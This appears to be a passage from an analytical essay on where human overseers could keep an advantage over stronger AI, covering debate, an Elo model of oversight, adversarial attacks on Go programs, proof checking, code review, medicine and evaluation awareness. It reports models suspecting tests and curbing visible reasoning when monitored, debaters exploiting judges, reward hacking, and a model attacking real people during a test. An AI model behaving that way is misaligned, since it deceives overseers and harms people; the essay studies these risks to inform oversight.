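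According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate hasn't consistently beaten answering directly when the judge can see the same information as the debaters. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The debaters probably were better at this in both experiments with people, so the missing quotations may explain more of the gap between 88% and 58%. The judges also differed, since Khan and colleagues had trained and selected theirs over several weeks.

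Both experiments also assigned the debaters their sides. In practice, two similar systems may agree on a wrong answer, leaving nothing to debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) used a more natural test, keeping only questions on which two models had disagreed before anyone assigned them sides.

Developers can also use debate to train models, with the judge's decision as the reward. A common problem in such training is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In another recent experiment, accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

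### Oversight as an Elo contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that is trying to get past it. Each player has a general rating and a separate Elo rating for its role in the game. If g is the general rating, the rating for the role, E, is

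- E₁ when g is at or below a lower threshold, g₁;
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and an upper threshold, g₂;
- E₂ when g is at or above g₂.

Below the lower threshold, a player is too weak for small improvements to matter, like a toddler playing chess. Above the upper threshold, a player has nothing left to gain, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Between the thresholds, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the task.

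A simplified case shows what this implies. Suppose α is the same for both players, neither has reached a threshold, and they would be evenly matched if their general ratings were equal. If the other system is Δ general points ahead, the Elo formula gives the overseer's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(αΔ/400)).

| General gap (Δ) | Chance if α = 0.5 | Chance if α = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
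| 200 | 36% | 24% |
| 400 | 24% | 9% |
| 800 | 9% | 1% |

General ability therefore matters less when α is low. Specialist skill could also make up for part of the gap. With α = 1 and a gap of 400, an extra 300 points at the task itself would raise an overseer's chance from 9% to 36%. Engels and colleagues' model doesn't include such specialists, because all overseers with the same general rating have the same skill at the task in it.

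The researchers fitted the model to results from four games played by language models. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above its overseer in general ability: 51.7% for judging a debate, 13.5% for finding the hidden enemy in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting deliberately hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a role-playing game. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

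These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each system checks a slightly stronger one. Suppose α is 1 and the overseer would have a 400-point advantage at the task if general ability were equal. It then has a 50% chance of successfully checking a system 400 general points ahead. If it first checks a system 200 points ahead, and that system checks the final one, each check succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time (0.76²). If the overseer has no such advantage, the extra step reduces the chance from 9% to 6%.

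The chain calculation assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently and that any system that passes becomes a trustworthy overseer. A single mistaken approval could undermine both assumptions. The model also reduces general ability to one number, and Chatbot Arena votes partly measure what people like. The researchers told the models to deceive the overseer, so the results may not apply to a model that deceives without being told to. Since no people acted as overseers, I trust the shape of the relationship more than any of the percentages.

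α can also differ between the two sides. In Mafia, greater general ability helped the overseers more than the deceivers. In the code game, it helped the model hiding the flaw more, mainly because stronger models more often produced working code. Once a hidden flaw worked, stronger models were no better at getting it past the overseer. People often found these flaws obvious, so we can't infer from the 10% figure how well a human programmer would do.

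### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

The Elo formula assumes that someone who beats a strong player will usually beat a weaker one too. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. Go programs had been stronger than the best human players for years when Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a strategy that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

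The researchers found KataGo's weakness by training a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of it. KataGo had learned by playing itself, but the adversary learned only how to beat KataGo. It could find out what KataGo's neural network would do in any position. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. When the researchers blocked that strategy and repeated the search, the new adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

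KataGo's search before each move is measured in visits, which are roughly the positions it examines. At 4,096 visits, where it already plays well above the best human level, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary ranked as a novice on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

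Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and learned the strategy. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. The opponent was a version of KataGo, the top-ranked program on the server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The same weakness affects other leading programs, including Leela Zero and Fine Art, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023).

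KataGo's estimated chance of winning was usually 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. Its developer, David Wu, explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that ring-shaped groups are rare when the program plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from, and what it learns from ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. Chess masters lose most of their memory advantage when the pieces are placed at random, and KataGo's skill likewise depended on familiar patterns. Unlike KataGo, the amateur could cope with the unfamiliar pattern.

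Pelrine needed both Go skill and the strategy that the automated search had found. The strategy involves luring KataGo into making the ring, surrounding it before KataGo responds to the threat, and holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Someone who didn't understand Go would have trouble learning this from game records. But KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Some people had noticed it, though. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, posting as lightvector, recalls testing several programs for it in about 2020 or 2021. The automated search found a way to use this known weakness to win nearly every game.

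This is one of the clearest cases of a weaker party exposing flaws in a much stronger one, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The adversary could lose any number of games without consequence, and it was immediately clear under the rules whether an attempt had worked. A search for flaws in a 30-year policy would have no such immediate feedback. A person who has learned about the rings can now correct KataGo in those positions, even though KataGo would win almost any ordinary game between them.

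### Did the defences work?

Finding the flaw was easier than removing it. From December 2022, Wu started a small fraction of KataGo's training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with rings. The improved program learned to beat the original adversary, but after more training the adversary won 47% of games against a May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds to expose the program to many variations. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. KataGo's type builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

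| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---:|---:|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% came from an entirely new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. The other three used variations on the ring. The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, though another adversary still won 42% at 65,536. But training the adversary that won 81% took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.

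Wu thinks an adversary usually finds one or two weaknesses and keeps using them, leaving many others undiscovered. Rings can differ in size, the stones inside them and how they connect to the rest of the board, and a program that has learned to handle some combinations may still misjudge others. People find most of these variations about equally easy. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks once the adversaries had found them. The programs they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the win rates may not apply to KataGo in late 2026.

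## In which kinds of oversight could people keep an advantage?

People are most likely to keep an advantage in oversight jobs that depend on more than skill, such as examining a patient in person or having the right to decide what an AI system should do. If the job is only to judge an answer from information that both the person and the AI have, there is little reason to expect people to stay ahead.

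### Skill, access and authority

One side has an advantage of skill if it judges better from the same information, and an advantage of access if it has something the other side lacks, such as a private fact or the ability to feel a patient's abdomen. Authority is the recognised right to decide, regardless of who judges better.

Contests often mix skill with access. Suppose a doctor who examines 100 patients gets 85 diagnoses right, while a model that reads the notes gets 80. If the same doctor would get only 75 right from the notes, the five-point lead splits into two parts:

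85 − 80 = (85 − 75) + (75 − 80) = 10 − 5.

The examination adds ten points to the doctor's score, but on equal information the doctor scores five points lower than the model. If the model received everything the doctor saw and felt, and gained as much from it, the model would lead by 90 to 85. A lead based on access to information can therefore end when someone installs a camera or connects a database, even if the model itself does not improve.

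Some information is harder to share with an AI system. A patient may tell a doctor something they don't want written down, or a company may be forbidden to share a customer's records. But these obstacles come from trust and law, and they could weaken if people came to trust AI systems with secrets. An AI system gains authority only if people grant it, no matter how accurate or well informed the system becomes. People can do that gradually, though, by approving whatever the system proposes.

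### Checking what a proof proves

In mathematics, people have already handed most of the checking to a program. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a proof of the theorem in the language of Lean, a proof checker. The proof has 13 million lines, so someone who read a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need 18 years to finish it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 later wrote a proof in 30 hours.

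Human checking was much slower and less certain. In 1993, Andrew Wiles presented what he believed was the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two months into an intensive review, one mathematician's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair.

People still have to check the formal statement, which can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone accidentally added the condition that a is larger than c, the equation would be trivially impossible, because aⁿ alone would exceed cⁿ. Lean would accept a very short, correct proof of this altered statement.

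For Fermat, a program could do even this check because people had already written and accepted a formal version of the theorem. The program compared the theorem's statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, and found that they matched.

The overseer also has to know what the proof assumes. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wrote a formal statement of another famous theorem using an axiom that lets any statement count as proved. This was harmless because he only wanted to state the theorem, without the proofs. But a supposed proof that used such an axiom would pass Lean's checks and establish nothing. This is easy to catch because Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, and Anthropic reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard ones.

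Van Doorn's theorem was the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. It is much harder to state than Fermat's. The list contains the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen further infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. A mistake in defining any of these could turn the result into a theorem about something else.

In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work revealed 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof, the most substantial of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton,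 Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in a published argument for that theorem and takes another route. Axiom is consulting about the list of errors with group theorists whose work the classification rests on. Experts are useful here because they may know what a careless sentence from decades ago was supposed to mean.

A team led from Tsinghua University had already formalised four major theorems on the way to the classification. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the team names faithfulness to the original text as one of its four main technical difficulties. When the team's system meets a doubtful case, it stops and passes the case to a person.

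This human skill may not last either. Several models could independently translate a formal definition back into ordinary language, then test it on examples with known answers. Poiroux, of the company Math, Inc., told Scientific American that Lean lacked the basic definitions in many areas. Someone must write them before any proof in those areas can begin. Agents can write definitions too, but that leaves more for a person to check. The mathematician who asked the question would still have private knowledge of which theorem they wanted, but they could explain it.

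### Reviewing code that other programs wrote

A code reviewer has to know what the software is for, what other systems rely on it and which failures would be expensive. Much of this is local knowledge. Experienced programmers may have used the same kind of knowledge in early 2025 to find the right place in their own projects' code faster than AI tools did.

The recent evidence is mostly about how much reviewers can handle. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes an October Ars Technica report on a study of more than 700 software firms. Coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced, but not the amount of software firms released. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) identifies the researchers as the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. Their November revision uses 445 million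 work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the likely reason is that AI speeds up the early stages while people still do the later ones. Suppose a team's reviewers spend 50 hours a week on 100 changes, or 30 minutes on each. If AI raises the number of changes to 125, the reviewers can either spend only 24 minutes on each change or fall behind by 25 changes a week. If they fall behind, after eight weeks they would have a backlog of 200 changes, which would take two weeks to review.

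Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI's code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem.

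None of this shows that people review code better than AI. A step can be slow because it needs a rare skill, or because nobody has been willing to automate it. A company could test whether its engineers review code better than an AI by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many each catches. The Harvard study alone also can't show whether the unreleased code would have been worth releasing.

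In the same survey, 47% said their organisations already relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written. The writer and reviewer may then share a misunderstanding, so the reviewer misses the faults it causes. Suppose 10% of changes contain a fault and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults that don't come from a shared misunderstanding. With an independent reviewer, 2% of changes still have a fault. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind half of the faults, it misses all of those (5% of changes) and a fifth of the rest (1%), so 6% of changes still have a fault.

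A human reviewer may therefore be useful because they make different mistakes, even if they make more of them. A model from another company might do the same more cheaply. Eastwood reports that researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. An agent with the project's full history, incident reports and customer complaints would have most of the information a long-serving engineer has. The engineer could still have to approve the release and take responsibility for it.

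### Who examines the patient?

A clinician who oversees a diagnostic model has to know whether the record matches the patient. If the notes describe a patient as alert but the patient is confused, a doctor at the bedside can correct a diagnosis that follows from the notes.

This advantage comes mainly from access to the patient, and the doctor may not keep it for long. A model could tell a less experienced person where to press and what to ask, then interpret the results. The strongest reason to keep an expert in the room is that experts sometimes notice things nobody told them to look for. Neonatal nurses recognised infections partly by signs that a checklist based on the medical literature would have left out. Cameras and monitors could record some of these signs, but to train a model on them, someone would first have to link them with outcomes in enough patients.

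Someone also has to take the cases that a model should hand over. That person needs to be better than the model on those cases, not on average. Radiologists were recently better than models at recognising the scans they couldn't solve, which suggests that this is a real skill. But as models get better at recognising and solving doubtful cases, the cases they hand over will be stranger and rarer. A doctor who sees only those cases gets little ordinary practice and may wait a long time to learn whether each decision was right.

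A hospital can look for the model's confident mistakes, which handovers miss, by having a doctor check a random sample of confident cases. If the model is wrong in 1% of these cases and the doctor recognises every error, the chance of finding no errors in 20 checks is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The hospital would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. This is feasible for a hospital that sees thousands of patients, but it requires doctors who can still make the diagnosis without the model.

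### Testing a model that suspects a test

People who test AI behaviour need to know whether a model would act the same way outside the test. They used to have one clear advantage, because they could distinguish tests from real use and the model couldn't, but that advantage is shrinking.

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that the UK's AISI published on 2 December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored.

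A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or behaving differently. In the worst case, though, suspicion could hide harmful behavior from testers. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of real runs, but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected one, 200 test runs would produce about ten incidents. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the expected number falls to 200 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.4, and there is a 67% chance that the testers see no incidents.

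Nobody knows how close real models are to this worst case. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own audits, in which an investigator used tools for reading a model's internal state and a judge scored the results. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema fairly complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the influence was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Readers need both facts to correct the test results.

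Making tests more realistic only partly prevents models from recognizing them. When AISI made its test environment more realistic, models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks inside it from real use. But when prompted, they could still tell alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, from harmless real tasks because of the tasks themselves. In an earlier round, two Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but AISI wrote that it couldn't rule out that they had behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

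Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, because a model that is careless about whether the people it harms are real is dangerous even if it believes they are simulated. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

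Machines already do much of the daily monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. People in this system mostly design the tests, investigate the alarms and decide how to respond.

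Outside evaluators need permission as well as skill. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need to see inside a model to detect awareness that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. They don't always get that access. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions and expects different terms in future. Still, even an excellent evaluator who has only the company's report can do little more than find contradictions in it.

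An AI investigator with the same access could read far more transcripts than any person. People are still worth involving because they are independent of the system under test. If the AI investigator is a copy of that system, or was trained in a similar way, it may have the same fault and overlook it.

### Deciding what counts as an acceptable risk

Some oversight decisions require value judgments that more accurate predictions can't settle. Suppose ten in every 1,000 people screened have cancer. At a strict threshold, a program recalls 50 people for further tests and finds eight of the cancers. At a looser one, it recalls 100 and finds nine. A model might predict these figures better than any doctor, but someone still has to decide whether finding one more cancer justifies 49 more false alarms.

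One view is that people should make such decisions because they have to live under them, even if a machine would choose better. The philosopher David Estlund made the general point in *Democratic Authority* (2008), replying to experts who claim a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he argues that power over others needs a justification they could reasonably accept, and that people can reasonably disagree about who is wise.

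John Danaher raises a similar concern about computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argues that public decisions lose legitimacy when they rest on algorithms that people can't understand or take part in. On this view, having an official sign the forms isn't enough to make those decisions legitimate.

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) supports the opposite conclusion. Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high, just as a defendant has a right not to lose their freedom because jurors ignored the evidence. He was writing about giving knowledgeable citizens more power, not about AI. But if competence is what justifies power, and an AI system makes more competent decisions than people do, it is hard to see why only people should hold power.

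The two sides disagree partly about whether "better" means the same thing no matter who decides. It often does. A plan that leaves a hospital without insulin is bad by almost anyone's standards, and Brennan's argument is strong in such cases. His argument is weaker for the screening threshold, because people who dread cancer and people who dread unnecessary biopsies can understand the figures equally well and still disagree. It also depends on having a reliable way to identify the competent party. For an AI system, that would mean first checking its judgment on the long-term questions that are hardest to check.

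If Estlund is right, human authority over goals could survive any increase in AI's accuracy. That authority isn't a measured lead over AI, and it doesn't guarantee good decisions. It can also become a formality. A committee that spends two minutes on each of 200 recommendations a day can still refuse any of them, but it has little chance of judging well which ones to refuse.

### Does using AI make experts worse?

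Several of these jobs need a person who can still do the work without AI. The most widely discussed evidence that this ability can fade comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. It measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

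In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval about 1.5 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI had made them less attentive when it was off.

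The study was observational. After the centres introduced AI, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used it, so doctors couldn't reserve it for difficult patients. But the main comparison was between two periods, with no group of similar centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose their skill in three months. The study's results with AI give these doubts some support. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the earlier rate without it. AI usually raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions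 may have become less favourable, although a loss of attention could have affected those examinations too.

The result justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse. A better experiment would randomly assign doctors, rather than examinations, to work with or without AI for several months, then ask all of them to read the same recordings unaided. It should also run long enough to show whether the skill returns, because a lapse in attention might disappear within days, whereas a doctor who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need retraining.

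### Where would the next experts come from?

Junior staff, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, tested this by asking 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half of them, chosen at random, were given an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant didn't make its users significantly faster on average.

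The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which reviewers of AI-written code have to do. The experiment was small and lasted one short session, so it can't show what happens over a career. People who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code, but participants chose their own approach, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

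A larger experiment supports the idea that the tool's design matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it than students who had never used it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers largely removed the harm. The participants were school pupils, not trainee professionals, but a junior doctor or programmer could use a tool built on the same principle.

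Trainees also need jobs to practise in. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compared occupations using American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The analysis allowed for shocks that hit a whole company at once, but payroll records can't prove that AI was the cause.

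If it was, each employer has a reason to make the problem worse. A firm that lets AI do its junior work saves money now and can hope to hire experienced reviewers later from firms that kept training people. If enough firms do this, there will be few such reviewers to hire. A hospital or software company that wants to keep its own reviewers could have trainees attempt some cases before they see the AI's answer, then show them the outcome. That would provide the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for expertise, but it would slow the work and cost money.
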